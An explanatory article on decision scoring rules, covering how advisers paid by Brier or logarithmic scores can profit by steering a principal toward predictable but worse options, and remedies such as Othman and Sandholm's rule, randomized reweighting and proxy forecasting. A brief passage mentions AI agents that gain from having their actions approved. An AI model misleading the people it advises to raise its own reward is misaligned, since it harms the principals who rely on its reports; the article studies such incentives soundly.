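# Decision Scoring Rules: Paying Advisers by the Outcomes of the Decisions They Inform

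## What is a scoring rule, and what changes when a decision follows the forecast?

A decision scoring rule is a formula for paying an adviser whose forecasts guide someone else's choice, based on what the adviser reported and what happened after the choice. The subject spans statistics, economics and computer science, and grew out of the older question of how to pay forecasters so that they do best by reporting honestly. Statisticians answered that question between 1950 and the early 1970s for events that the forecast cannot influence, such as tomorrow's weather. Paying for advice about a decision is harder because the decision-maker sees only the consequences of the option they choose.

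*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The company is the principal, which makes the decision and pays for advice. It consults an adviser (many papers write "expert" or "agent") who knows more about the energy business. There are two actions, solar and wind, and for simplicity two outcomes, profit and loss. The adviser's beliefs are probabilities of each outcome under each action, such as a 0.7 chance of profit from solar and a 0.4 chance from wind. Arranged with one row per action, these probabilities form what the paper calls an action-outcome matrix. The company wants to know the adviser's true matrix, but it can only ask for a report, observe what happens, and base the payment on the two.

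The basic model assumes that the adviser wants the highest expected payment, is indifferent to risk, has no stake in which project the company picks, and already holds the relevant beliefs without having to work for them. Few real consultants fit this description, but it isolates the effect of the payment formula, so vested interests and laziness can't explain any dishonesty that remains.

### Paying for a single forecast

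Leave wind aside for a moment, and suppose that the company has already committed itself to solar. It only wants to know the chance of a profit. A scoring rule S takes the reported probability p and the eventual outcome, and returns a number, which the company pays out. Since the adviser has to report before the outcome is known, the quantity that matters is the expected score, the average of the two possible payments weighted by the adviser's own beliefs. For an adviser who believes q and reports p, it is

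q × S(p, profit) + (1 − q) × S(p, loss).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, reporting p = q gives an expected score at least as high as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen and colleagues point out, but not strictly proper, because the adviser earns the same whatever they report. A less trivial case is the zero-one score, one of the examples in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). It pays out whenever the outcome that the adviser called more likely happens. An adviser who believes 0.7 earns the same from reporting 0.6, 0.7 or 0.99, so the company learns little beyond which outcome the adviser thinks is more likely.

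Some payment schemes that look sensible are not proper. Suppose the company pays the adviser the probability the adviser gave to the outcome that occurred. If the adviser believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, the expected payment for reporting p is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This increases with p, so the adviser does best by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

The standard remedy comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau at a time when, by his account, meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to grade forecasts. The quadratic score he proposed now bears his name. In one common version, the adviser receives twice the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. With two outcomes this simplifies to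 1 − 2(1 − p)² after a profit and 1 − 2p² after a loss. Here is what an adviser who believes 0.7 can expect from four different reports:

| Reported chance of profit | Score after a profit | Score after a loss | Expected score at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score after a profit by 0.16 and lowers the score after a loss by 0.64. The adviser thinks a profit somewhat more than twice as likely as a loss, which is not nearly enough to make that trade worthwhile. Some algebra shows that the same holds for every belief and every misreport, because the expected score equals

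1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q, so the Brier rule is strictly proper. Small misreports are penalized only slightly, however. Shading a forecast by 0.05 lowers the expected score by 0.005. The company can multiply all the scores by a positive constant to increase the money an adviser loses by misreporting, and it can add a fixed fee. Honest reporting remains the adviser's best choice under both changes.

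### Why predictable events pay more

The Brier rule is one member of a large family, and a single theorem describes the whole of it. McCarthy stated a version in 1956, Savage developed the idea in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous general form. Apart from some technical conditions, the proper scoring rules are exactly those that one can build from a convex function, meaning a curve that never bulges above the straight line between two of its points. For a yes/no event, pick such a function G on the interval from 0 to 1, write G′ for its slope, and set

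S(p, yes) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, no) = G(p) − pG′(p).

If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper.

Geometrically, an adviser who reports p in effect picks the straight line that touches the curve G at p. The expected score is the height of that line at the adviser's true belief q. Because G is convex, it lies on or above all its tangent lines, so the adviser gets the highest expected score by reporting q, which picks the line that touches the curve there. For the Brier rule, G(p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p). If the adviser believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, the expected score is 0.50, the height of the tangent at 0.9 above the point 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives 0.58, the height of the curve at that point. These are the two expected scores in the table.

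The height of the curve, G(q), is what an honest adviser with belief q expects to earn. Under the Brier rule, that is 0.50 at a probability of 0.5, 0.58 at 0.7, 0.82 at 0.9 or 0.1, and 1 for a certainty. An honest adviser therefore expects to earn more from events that are easier to predict, regardless of skill. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has the best possible forecast of the toss but still earns only 0.50, because the forecast is off by 0.5 whichever side comes up.

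Every proper scoring rule has this feature, not only Brier's. A rule that treats the two outcomes differently can move the low point of the curve away from one half, but it cannot give the curve a hump. The curve is convex, so an adviser with an uncertain belief never expects to earn more than the average of what the two certainties would earn, weighted by their probabilities. Under a strictly proper rule, the uncertain adviser always expects to earn less than that average.

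In ordinary forecasting, the higher pay for easy events is mostly a nuisance for whoever compares forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across places or seasons confuses a forecaster's performance with the intrinsic predictability of the weather. Meteorologists often correct for this with skill scores, which measure the improvement over a reference forecast such as the local historical average, although the corrected rule is generally no longer proper. A forecaster asked about Tuesday's rain in Seattle cannot choose to predict rain in the Sahara instead, so the higher pay for easy events gives the forecaster no reason to lie.

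### What the decision changes

Now suppose the company is considering wind again. It asks the adviser for the chance of profit under each project, and it has a decision rule, a fixed way of turning the report into an action. The obvious choice is the max decision rule, which picks the action with the best reported prospects. The company invests, sees a profit or a loss, and pays the adviser the Brier score for the forecast about the project it chose. It can't score the other forecast because it never sees how the other project would have turned out.

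With the beliefs given above, the adviser does best by reporting honestly. Reports of 0.7 for solar and 0.4 for wind lead the company to choose solar, and the adviser expects 0.58. Steering the company to wind would bring at most 0.52. But suppose the adviser gives wind only a 0.1 chance of profit. Honest reports still lead to solar and 0.58. If the adviser instead reports 0.05 for solar and 0.1 for wind, the company chooses wind and the adviser expects 0.82, although the company's chance of profit falls from 70 per cent to 10 per cent.

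The company is unlikely to discover the lie, because the false forecast was about solar and the company never tries solar. The wind project will probably lose money, as the adviser forecast, so the adviser's record will look excellent. If the company could observe both projects and pay a Brier score on each, the false solar report would lower the adviser's expected score by 0.845, far more than the adviser could gain by steering the choice. The adviser is tempted to lie only because the company can't observe the project it rejects.

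The adviser's report is thus a forecast that also helps to select which forecast the company will check. The higher pay for predictable events, harmless in Seattle, now gives the adviser a reason to push the principal towards predictable actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give a stark example in which the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action leads to one poor outcome for certain. Under the Brier rule, an honest prediction earns 1 for the bad action and 1/m for the best action. With ten possible outcomes, recommending the bad action pays ten times as much. Other strictly proper rules have the same problem. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), describes a case with the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome. The adviser again gains by misleading the principal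 into the action with the lower variance.

Not every forecast that informs a decision has this problem. Someone who asks for the chance of rain before deciding whether to carry an umbrella can check the forecast either way, since the rain does not depend on the umbrella. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the principal can observe a relevant state of the world whatever it does, it can score even a recommendation it ignored, by asking how well the recommended action would have done. If the principal always follows the advice and sees only the chosen action's outcome, the ordinary logic fails, because the advice determines what the principal observes. Business strategy mostly belongs to the second case. So does an example in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011), in which a broadcaster with two new shows and one free slot will never learn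 how many viewers the rejected show would have drawn.

### Asking for predictions or for a recommendation

So far the company has asked for the whole matrix, but it could ask the simpler question of which project to choose. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Payment for predictions has to make the adviser accurate about every row, including rows the principal will probably never test, while payment for a recommendation only has to make the adviser want what the principal wants.

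That second aim can be much easier to meet. Chen and colleagues suggest offering the adviser a percentage of the realised profit. Suppose a successful project brings in $1 million and a failed one brings in nothing. If the chance of profit is 0.7 with solar and 0.1 with wind, a 1 per cent stake is worth $7,000 in expectation with solar and $1,000 with wind. The adviser recommends solar, and the company can follow the advice, but it doesn't learn the 0.7 probability or how close the two options were. The company could also ask for a prediction about the recommended action alone, as in the set-up that Oesterheld and Conitzer study. But their example shows that rewarding the prediction carelessly can lead to a worse recommendation.

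Under the max decision rule, asking for predictions is similar to asking for a recommendation, since an adviser who reports 0.05 for solar and 0.1 for wind has in effect recommended wind. A full set of predictions is useful mainly when the principal wants to apply its own judgement to the choice or understand the options before making it. Even then, it must know which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives an example with two actions and four outcomes that range from exceeding a target to major failure. The first action has a 0.70 probability of at least meeting the target and the second has 0.75, so a principal who asks only about success prefers the second. But the second also has a 0.20 probability of major failure, against 0.05 for the first, and a principal who had asked about that would have chosen the first. Here too, the principal doesn't see what the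 untaken action would have led to, and it may never find out that it asked the wrong question.

The study of these problems began with Hanson's *Decision Markets* (1999), which proposed letting speculators bet on the outcome of each possible choice and reading the prices as advice. For instance, they could bet on a firm's stock price if it keeps its chief executive and if it doesn't. As Chen and Kash observe, Hanson did not analyse whether traders in such markets would have reason to reveal what they know. Othman and Sandholm studied these incentives in 2010. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) called their work the first explicit, formal treatment of a principal who decides on the basis of expert forecasts. They considered actions with two possible outcomes and principals who choose without any randomness, and found that strict properness is lost when a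 decision follows the forecast. They left open the case where the principal chooses partly at random. A year later, Chen and Kash characterised the proper scoring rules for every decision rule, random or not, and for any finite number of outcomes.

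## Can one adviser be paid to be honest about every option?

Othman and Sandholm (2010) analyzed the case of one adviser, projects that either succeed or fail, and a company that chooses among them by a non-random rule the adviser knows in advance. They proved that no payment formula can make honesty about every project the adviser's only best choice. They also found a formula under which the adviser does best by leading the company to the best project and truthfully reporting its chance of success, which may be enough for a company that only wants to choose well.

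### Two advisers who disagree only about wind

The impossibility proof uses two possible advisers, Ann and Ben, only one of whom the company will hire. Both believe solar has a 0.7 chance of profit, but Ann gives wind a 0.4 chance and Ben gives it 0.1. An honest report from either would lead the company to choose solar.

Ann could hand in her own beliefs, or she could hand in Ben's. Her own report earns her, on average,

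A = 0.7 × (payment for Ann's report after a profit) + 0.3 × (payment for Ann's report after a loss).

Ben's report would earn her B, the same sum calculated with the payments for his report. Ben shares her belief about solar, and both reports lead to solar, so he arrives at the same A and B. Honesty can be Ann's only best choice only if A is greater than B, but Ben's case requires B to be greater than A, so no payment formula can work for both.

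The proof works for any payment formula, including one that takes the wind forecast into account. It only needs two different reports that lead to the same action and agree about that action. Every decision rule without randomness has such a pair. Suppose the adviser can report three possible chances for each project, which makes nine possible reports. If no two reports leading to solar agreed about solar, at most three reports could lead to solar, one for each possible solar chance. Likewise, at most three could lead to wind. The other three would lead to neither project, but the rule must pick one for every report. The result therefore also covers a company that always picks solar, or one that picks the worst project.

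Chen and colleagues give the intuition in one line: advisers have no incentive to be accurate about actions that the principal never tests. (A principal who sometimes chooses at random does test them, at a cost.)

The comparison of Ann and Ben also limits rules that are merely proper, where honesty only has to be one of the best choices. Under such a rule, A must be at least B and B at least A, so A equals B. Ann and Ben therefore expect the same pay for honesty, even though they disagree about wind. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) state the general version in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, a paper on forecasts that change what they predict. Under a proper rule, forecasts about untaken actions can affect the payment only by affecting which action the principal takes.

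### Honesty about the chosen project

Othman and Sandholm therefore aimed for a weaker property. A scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for a given decision rule if honesty is always among the adviser's best choices, and misstating the chance of success for the action the principal takes strictly lowers the adviser's expected score. Lies about the other actions may leave that score unchanged.

This wording of the definition is from Chen and Kash, who corrected a small fault in the original. Suppose solar and wind both have a 0.5 chance, and the adviser reports 0.4 for solar and 0.5 for wind. The company chooses wind, and the adviser loses nothing by lying about solar. The original definition did not allow for such ties, although this tie does the company no harm.

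The familiar scoring rules do not have even this weaker property. In Othman and Sandholm's example, one action has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25. Call them solar and wind again. The company uses the max decision rule, and it pays one plus the logarithmic score in base 10. An honest adviser leads the company to solar and expects

1 + log 0.5 ≈ 0.70.

If the adviser instead reports 0.2 for solar and tells the truth about wind, the company chooses wind and the adviser expects

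1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The lie raises the adviser's pay by about 8 per cent and halves the company's chance of success. Boeken and colleagues find the same incentive to lie when they replace the logarithmic score with a version of the Brier score whose best possible value is zero. The adviser then expects −0.25 from honesty and about −0.19 from lying.

Both scores again pay the adviser for predictability, and wind's probable failure is easier to predict than solar's coin toss.

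### Why pay must rise with the chance of success

G(p) is what an honest adviser expects to earn from an event with probability p. Suppose solar's true chance of success is p and wind's is q, which is lower than p but above zero. If the adviser is honest about both, the company chooses solar and the adviser expects to earn G(p). If the adviser instead tells the truth about wind but claims that solar's chance is even lower, the company chooses wind and pays G(q) on average, because the forecast for wind is accurate. Honesty is a best choice only if G(p) is at least as large as G(q). Since this must hold for any such p and q, G must never fall as the chance of success rises.

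For a rule that is strictly proper in ordinary forecasting, this condition is also sufficient. Whichever project the adviser steers the company towards, the adviser's expected pay is at most G at that project's true chance, and only a truthful forecast for that project reaches that maximum. If G rises throughout, the project with the best chance has the highest maximum. The adviser therefore does best by steering the company to that project and reporting its chance correctly. This holds for any number of projects.

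Most common scoring rules fail the condition because they are symmetric, meaning they treat the two outcomes alike. Forecasting a 0.8 chance of success and seeing a success earns the same as forecasting a 0.2 chance and seeing a failure. So G(0.25) equals G(0.75), and the same is true of every pair of chances that add up to one. If G may never fall, it has to stay level between 0.25 and 0.75, and the same argument for more extreme pairs makes it level everywhere. The only symmetric rule left is a flat fee, which gives the adviser no reason to be accurate. Othman and Sandholm's second impossibility result is that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for the max decision rule.

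Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, G falls as the probability of success goes from 0 to one half, then rises as it goes from one half to 1. These symmetric rules would therefore work if the company knew beforehand that every project had at least an even chance of success. They fail only when an inferior project's probability is further from one half than the best project's, but a principal who needs an adviser can seldom rule out such a project.

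Asymmetric rules existed well before 2010. In *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994), Winkler observed that the rules in use all had their lowest honest expected score at one half. He proposed a family of asymmetric rules to measure skill more fairly, and tried one on rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. These rules put the low point at a baseline, such as the usual frequency of rain in the area. This suits judging meteorologists, because matching the baseline takes no skill. It does not solve the company's problem, which requires a low point at zero, because G still falls as p rises from zero to the baseline. For example, the quadratic rule G(p) = (p − 0.3)² has its low point at 0.3. If solar has a 0.3 chance and wind 0.05, an honest adviser earns nothing on average, while one who steers the company to wind earns 0.0625.

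### A rule that works

The simplest strictly convex curve that rises all the way from 0 to 1 is G(p) = p². Gneiting and Raftery's formula turns any such curve into payments. The slope of p² is 2p, so an adviser who reports p for the chosen project receives

f(p) = p² + (1 − p) × 2p = 1 − (1 − p)² after a success, and

g(p) = p² − p × 2p = −p² after a failure.

Othman and Sandholm found this rule. An adviser who believes that the chosen project has chance q of success, and reports p, expects a payment of q² − (p − q)². The first term rewards the adviser for leading the company to a project with a high chance of success, and the second penalizes any difference between the adviser's report and belief.

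In the example, an honest adviser now expects 0.25. Steering the company to wind brings 0.0625 at most. Talking up the better project does not pay either, since an adviser who reports 0.6 for solar expects 0.24. Here is the honest expected score under both rules:

| True chance of success of the chosen project | One plus base-10 log score | Othman and Sandholm's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.859 | 0.010 |
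| 0.25 | 0.756 | 0.063 |
| 0.50 | 0.699 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.756 | 0.563 |
| 0.90 | 0.859 | 0.810 |

The new rule, given by f and g, is half the earlier Brier score minus one half, plus a bonus of 1 whenever the project succeeds. For a fixed project, the bonus doesn't change the best forecast, because the report doesn't affect whether the adviser gets it. The bonus matters only for the choice between projects, where it counteracts the adviser's preference for predictable failures. A bonus of 1 is the smallest that works here. With a smaller one, G reaches its minimum at a chance of success above zero, so the adviser would still prefer some hopeless projects to slightly better ones. No fixed bonus can fix this problem for the logarithmic score, because the slope of its G tends to minus infinity as the chance of success approaches zero.

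The adviser always loses by steering the company to a worse project, but the loss can be very small. It equals the difference between the two projects' chances of success multiplied by the sum of those chances. Steering the company to a project with a 0.92 chance instead of one with a 0.95 chance costs the adviser 0.056, but the loss is only 0.002 when the chances are 0.02 and 0.05. A company choosing among projects that are all unlikely to succeed might therefore want to offer a larger bonus. If it pays 2 for a success instead of 1, the loss in the second case rises to 0.032. The larger the bonus, the more the adviser's contract resembles a stake in the project, which a later section discusses.

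Some later summaries of the 2010 paper overlook this rule. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* credits Othman and Sandholm with showing that a principal cannot use one adviser's predictions to take the best available action with certainty. This overstates their result, because their own rule lets a principal do so. *Beyond Self-Resolution* correctly limits the result to symmetric rules.

### What the company still doesn't learn

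An adviser who honestly reports 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind expects to be paid 0.25, and would expect the same after reporting 0.49 or zero for wind. From the payment rule alone, the company can infer that wind is no better than solar, since otherwise the adviser would have gained by saying so, but it can't tell whether the choice was close. If solar later becomes unavailable, the company can't safely rely on the wind forecast to decide whether wind is worth building at all. Understating the wind forecast doesn't reduce the adviser's expected payment, so even a trivial outside reason to do it, such as wanting the recommendation to look decisive, would be enough.

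The rule also requires whoever writes the contract to know which outcome the principal wants. This is easy for a company that prefers profit to loss, but harder when there are many outcomes. Chen and Kash extend the rule by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the principal values it. The adviser receives 2Uu − U², where U is the expected utility of the chosen action according to the adviser's report and u is the utility of the outcome that occurs. With utilities of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the rule above.

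The utilities can't be negative, or an honest adviser may earn more from a worse project. If a loss counts as −1 and a profit as 1, a project with a 0.1 chance of profit has an expected utility of −0.8 and pays the adviser 0.64, while one with a 0.6 chance has an expected utility of 0.2 and pays 0.04. Moving the scale so that the worst outcome counts as zero solves this. The payment also depends on the forecast only through the expected utility, U, which is harder to fix. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a guaranteed middle outcome and an even gamble between the extremes earn the adviser the same. Chen and Kash call the extended rule quasi-strictly proper, but with three or more outcomes the adviser strictly loses only by misreporting U, so the company may not find out whether it is buying a safe project or a gamble.

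*Joint Scoring Rules* explains why researchers would still like a symmetric rule. Such a rule would pay for accuracy without anyone having to state preferences over all the outcomes. Stating those preferences completely is a well-known difficulty in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

### The company has to choose by the numbers

So far the company has taken whichever project has the higher reported chance, but real principals often have other considerations. Suppose solar costs more to build, so the company will choose it only if its chance of profit is at least ten percentage points higher than wind's. The true chances are 0.49 for solar and 0.40 for wind. If the adviser reports them honestly, the company chooses wind and the adviser expects 0.16 under Othman and Sandholm's rule. If the adviser instead reports 0.50 for solar, the company chooses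 solar and the adviser expects 0.24. This time the lie is about the project the company takes, so the rule is no longer even quasi-strictly proper.

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem is general. If the payments change continuously with the report, a quasi-strictly proper rule can exist only if the decision switches between two actions at reports that give them equal chances of success. Suppose a report is on the borderline between two actions whose true chances of success are p and q. A tiny change in the report can switch the action while barely changing the payments for success and failure. The adviser's expected pay then jumps by the difference between p and q times the difference between the two payments. Unless that jump is zero, an adviser whose beliefs lie just on the less profitable side of the borderline will nudge the report across it. The jump is zero only if p equals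 q or if success and failure pay the same. Success and failure can't pay the same along a whole borderline when the rule strictly rewards accuracy, so p must equal q.

The theorem depends on the payments being continuous. Chen and Kash describe a principal who takes the action whose chance of success is furthest from one half, perhaps from a preference for certainty. This principal switches between actions with chances of 0.3 and 0.7, which are far from equal, and still has a quasi-strictly proper rule, built from G(p) = (p − 0.5)². The payments under that rule jump at the switch. The adviser earns more from a success than from a failure when the principal takes the 0.7 action, and less when the principal takes the 0.3 action.

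Jumps can also solve the problem for the company with the expensive solar project. The company can keep G(p) = p² for wind, use (p − 0.1)² for solar, and derive a separate payment formula from each. In the example, an honest adviser then expects 0.16 from wind and could expect at most 0.152 from getting solar chosen. The two expected payments are equal exactly when solar's probability is ten points higher than wind's, so the adviser starts to prefer solar at the same point as the company does.

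That repair works only if the company knows its own threshold when it writes the contract. Boeken and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, an ordinary scoring rule applied to the chosen action's forecast can't keep the adviser honest under every decision rule a principal might use. If a company promises to take the project with the better odds, but the adviser expects cost or office politics to decide, the report that maximizes the adviser's expected pay changes.

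## Does choosing at random restore honesty, and what does it cost?

An adviser who expects the company to build solar loses nothing by lying about wind, and one who expects cost or office politics to influence the choice may lie about solar too. Both problems disappear if the company chooses at random and adjusts the adviser's pay accordingly. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved this in 2011 in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The decision rule must have full support, meaning that every project has some chance of being chosen, whatever the adviser reports.

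Let d be the chance that the company gives to a project, and let s be any strictly proper scoring rule, such as Brier's. The company draws a project, observes the outcome, and pays

s(report for the chosen project, outcome) ÷ d.

To find the adviser's expected pay, multiply each project's expected payment by its chance, then add up the results. The chances cancel:

sum of d × (expected score ÷ d) = sum of expected scores.

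This is the total the adviser would expect if the company could carry out every project and pay an ordinary score on each. The adviser's only best choice is therefore to be honest about all of them. The total doesn't depend on the lottery, so the adviser also gains nothing by influencing it.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked than others, students will study for those and neglect the rest. The remedy is to give every question some chance and divide each mark by that chance, so that a question with one chance in ten counts ten times over. Each student's expected grade then equals the total for a fully marked exam. (A later section applies the same idea to random audits of the verdicts on an AI's work.)

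### An example with one chance in ten

Suppose an adviser gives solar a 0.5 chance of profit and wind a 0.25 chance. The company builds the project with the higher reported chance with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It scores the adviser with the Brier score. An honest adviser expects a score of 0.5 on solar and 0.625 on wind, so the expected pay is their sum, 1.125.

The actual payment varies much more. If the company draws solar, it divides the score of 0.5 by 0.9 and pays 0.56, whether or not solar makes a profit. If it draws wind, it multiplies the score by ten, so the payment is 8.75 if wind loses money and −1.25 if it makes a profit.

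Suppose the adviser now reports 0.2 for solar to make wind the favourite, the same lie that paid off under the logarithmic score. The solar forecast is off by 0.3, so the expected pay falls by 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, from 1.125 to 0.945. The loss would be the same under any other lottery that gives every option a positive probability.

The company's own chance of profit is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475, so the lottery lowers it by 0.025. If a successful project brings in $1 million, the lottery costs the company $25,000 on average. In return, the company learns that wind's chance is 0.25, which it could not learn under Othman and Sandholm's rule. If a company has one adviser and only wants to build the better project, it has no reason to pay for this, since their rule already achieves that without a lottery.

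### Why every project needs a chance

The comparison of Ann and Ben, who disagree only about wind, also proves that the lottery must have full support. If it gives wind no chance, any given report earns both of them the same on average, so honesty can't be the only best choice for both. In a market with several advisers, every lottery that could result must have full support, because a later adviser may change the lottery and honesty has to be the only best choice under each one.

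With a single adviser there is a small loophole, because the adviser's own report sets the lottery. The proof then needs two reports that differ only about wind and lead to the same lottery, one that rules out wind. Some decision rules have no such pair. Chen and Kash describe a principal who takes each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If the adviser reports 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind, this principal builds solar with probability two-thirds. The principal rules out wind only if the adviser gives it no chance of success, so all reports that rule out wind give it the same chance, zero.

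The matching payment is twice the sum of the reported chances if the project succeeds, minus the sum of their squares whether or not it succeeds. The adviser's expected payment is then the sum of the squares of the true chances minus the sum of the squared errors, so it is highest only when the adviser reports both chances honestly. The payments stay modest, at 1.19 after a profit and −0.31 after a loss in the example. But the company builds the worse project a third of the time, which lowers its chance of success by 0.083, more than three times as much as before.

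This exception is always narrow. Chen and colleagues proved that any report that rules out an action has another report arbitrarily close to it that gives every action some chance of being chosen. They doubt that the exception has any practical use.

The proportional rule also stops working when several advisers forecast in turn and each is paid for the improvement over the previous forecast. In Chen and Kash's example, an adviser who agrees with the current forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 does best by changing both to 0.75. Dividing an ordinary score by the probability of choosing the action taken avoids this, because the lottery then affects neither the adviser's expected score nor the previous forecast's.

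### Randomness is not enough without reweighting

Othman and Sandholm remarked in 2010 that small random deviations from the decision rule do not help. They were right about payments that ignore the odds. Suppose the company keeps its 0.9 lottery but pays the plain Brier score. An honest adviser expects

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.5125.

An adviser who reports 0.24 for solar and tells the truth about wind makes wind the favourite and expects a score of 0.599. The false solar forecast lowers the score only if the company builds solar, which now happens one time in ten. Dividing the score by that chance makes the penalty ten times as large, which exactly offsets its rarity.

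The company could also keep the scores unchanged and use a much more even lottery. In this example, it would have to build the less favoured project about 38 per cent of the time before honesty became the adviser's best choice. That would lower the probability of success by almost 0.1, and the forecasts would have little influence on what the company built.

### Rare choices need large payments

With reweighting, the company can make the chance of building wind as small as it likes without weakening the adviser's incentives. The honest adviser expects 1.125 in every row of this table, but the payments become more and more extreme:

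| Chance of building wind | Success probability given up | Pay after choosing solar | Pay if wind fails | Pay if wind succeeds | Standard deviation of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.56 | 8.75 | −1.25 | 2.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.51 | 87.50 | −12.50 | 7.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.50 | 875.00 | −125.00 | 24.02 |

If the company halves the success probability it gives up by choosing at random, the largest payment doubles. No payment formula avoids this in a market with several advisers. Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that if the probability of choosing some action can come arbitrarily close to zero, the principal's worst-case loss has no upper limit.

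Scaling down all the payments makes them affordable but weakens the incentives by the same factor. In the last row, dividing by 100 brings the largest payment down to 8.75, but misreporting solar by 0.1 then costs the adviser only 0.0002 instead of 0.02. The company can remove the negative payments more easily, by adding 1 to every score before dividing. This raises the expected pay by only 2 but more than doubles the largest payment.

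A principal with a fixed budget can use it to set the lottery's odds. The expected payment doesn't depend on those odds, so the principal should give the best action as high a chance as the budget allows. Chen and colleagues call this decision rule approx-max. With one adviser, the principal divides the largest score that each action might require by the budget to get that action's minimum chance. If the budget is 10 and wind's score could be as high as 0.875, wind needs a chance of at least 0.0875, and solar can have the rest. If the minimum chances add up to more than one, no lottery fits the budget.

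All of this assumes that the adviser is indifferent to risk, which is harder to believe when most of the expected pay comes from an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance. An adviser who dislikes risk would move the wind forecast from 0.25 towards 0.5, where the adviser is paid the same whether the outcome is a profit or a loss.

### Will the company keep to the lottery?

Once the forecasts are in, the company would rather build solar than choose at random. In the 2011 paper, Chen and colleagues describe a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two software developers to keep the forecasts honest. They call this "simply not credible behavior" and expect that decision markets will need a more credible mechanism before anyone can use them in practice. If the adviser expects the company to ignore a draw that picks wind, the adviser no longer has a reason to get the wind forecast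 right, because it would again go untested.

The harm done by keeping a promise to sometimes choose at random depends on how bad the worst option is. A company could probably accept an occasional second-best solar site. A hospital can't give one patient in ten a treatment that its adviser expects to be fatal, and even one in a thousand would be hard to defend. The hospital could remove that treatment from the list before asking the adviser, but it would need to know already that the treatment was likely to be fatal, which is what it wanted the adviser to tell it.

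The company also has to know the exact odds, although the adviser doesn't. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) apply the same division to tradable contracts in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, and point out that forecasters only need to trust that the rule has full support, meaning that every action has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues note that the company doesn't have to settle the odds in advance. It can read the forecasts first and then choose any lottery with full support. Cost and office politics can therefore influence the odds without tempting the adviser to lie, provided the company pays according to the odds it actually used.

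A board that "usually" follows the forecast has no exact probability to divide by, and using the wrong one brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose the company announces a 0.9 chance of building the favourite and pays accordingly, but actually builds it 95 per cent of the time. An adviser who knows this expects a payment of 0.840 for reporting honestly. Reporting 0.33 for solar and 0.34 for wind raises the expected payment to 0.864 and makes wind, the worse project, the favourite.

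Reweighting also works only on payments that the principal controls. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that gain from having their actions approved, and notes that reweighting is unavailable when the agent has its own stake in the decision. A later section discusses such advisers.

### Forecasting something the company will see anyway

The company needs a lottery only because it scores forecasts against project outcomes, and it can't observe the outcomes of projects it doesn't build. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose scoring forecasts against a proxy that the company will observe whichever project it builds, so that it can always build the best one.

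In the basic version, the company has a private, imperfect signal about one of the projects, perhaps from its own engineer. The advisers, who have signals of their own, forecast the company's signal instead of whether the project will make a profit. The company scores these forecasts against its signal, combines all the information, and chooses the most promising project. An adviser's pay doesn't depend on which project the company chooses, so the adviser has nothing to gain from steering the choice.

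In the simulations that Wang and Pfeiffer ran, a signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the project would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An adviser who gives a project a chance p of success should therefore forecast a favourable signal with probability

1/3 + p/3.

This formula leaves solar's 0.5 unchanged and turns wind's 0.25 into 0.417, and the company can reverse it to recover p. Because the signal is noisy, the forecasts are only a third as far apart as the adviser's beliefs. Under the Brier score, a given misstatement of p therefore costs the adviser a ninth as much as it would if the company scored the outcome itself. Multiplying the payments by nine restores the incentive. A less reliable signal needs a larger multiplier, but unlike a lottery's, this multiplier doesn't grow as the company becomes more determined to build the best project.

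The company has a signal about only one project, so it can score only the forecasts about that project. The advisers must not know in advance which project that will be, or they would have no reason to be accurate about the other. In effect, chance determines which forecast the company checks, rather than which project it builds.

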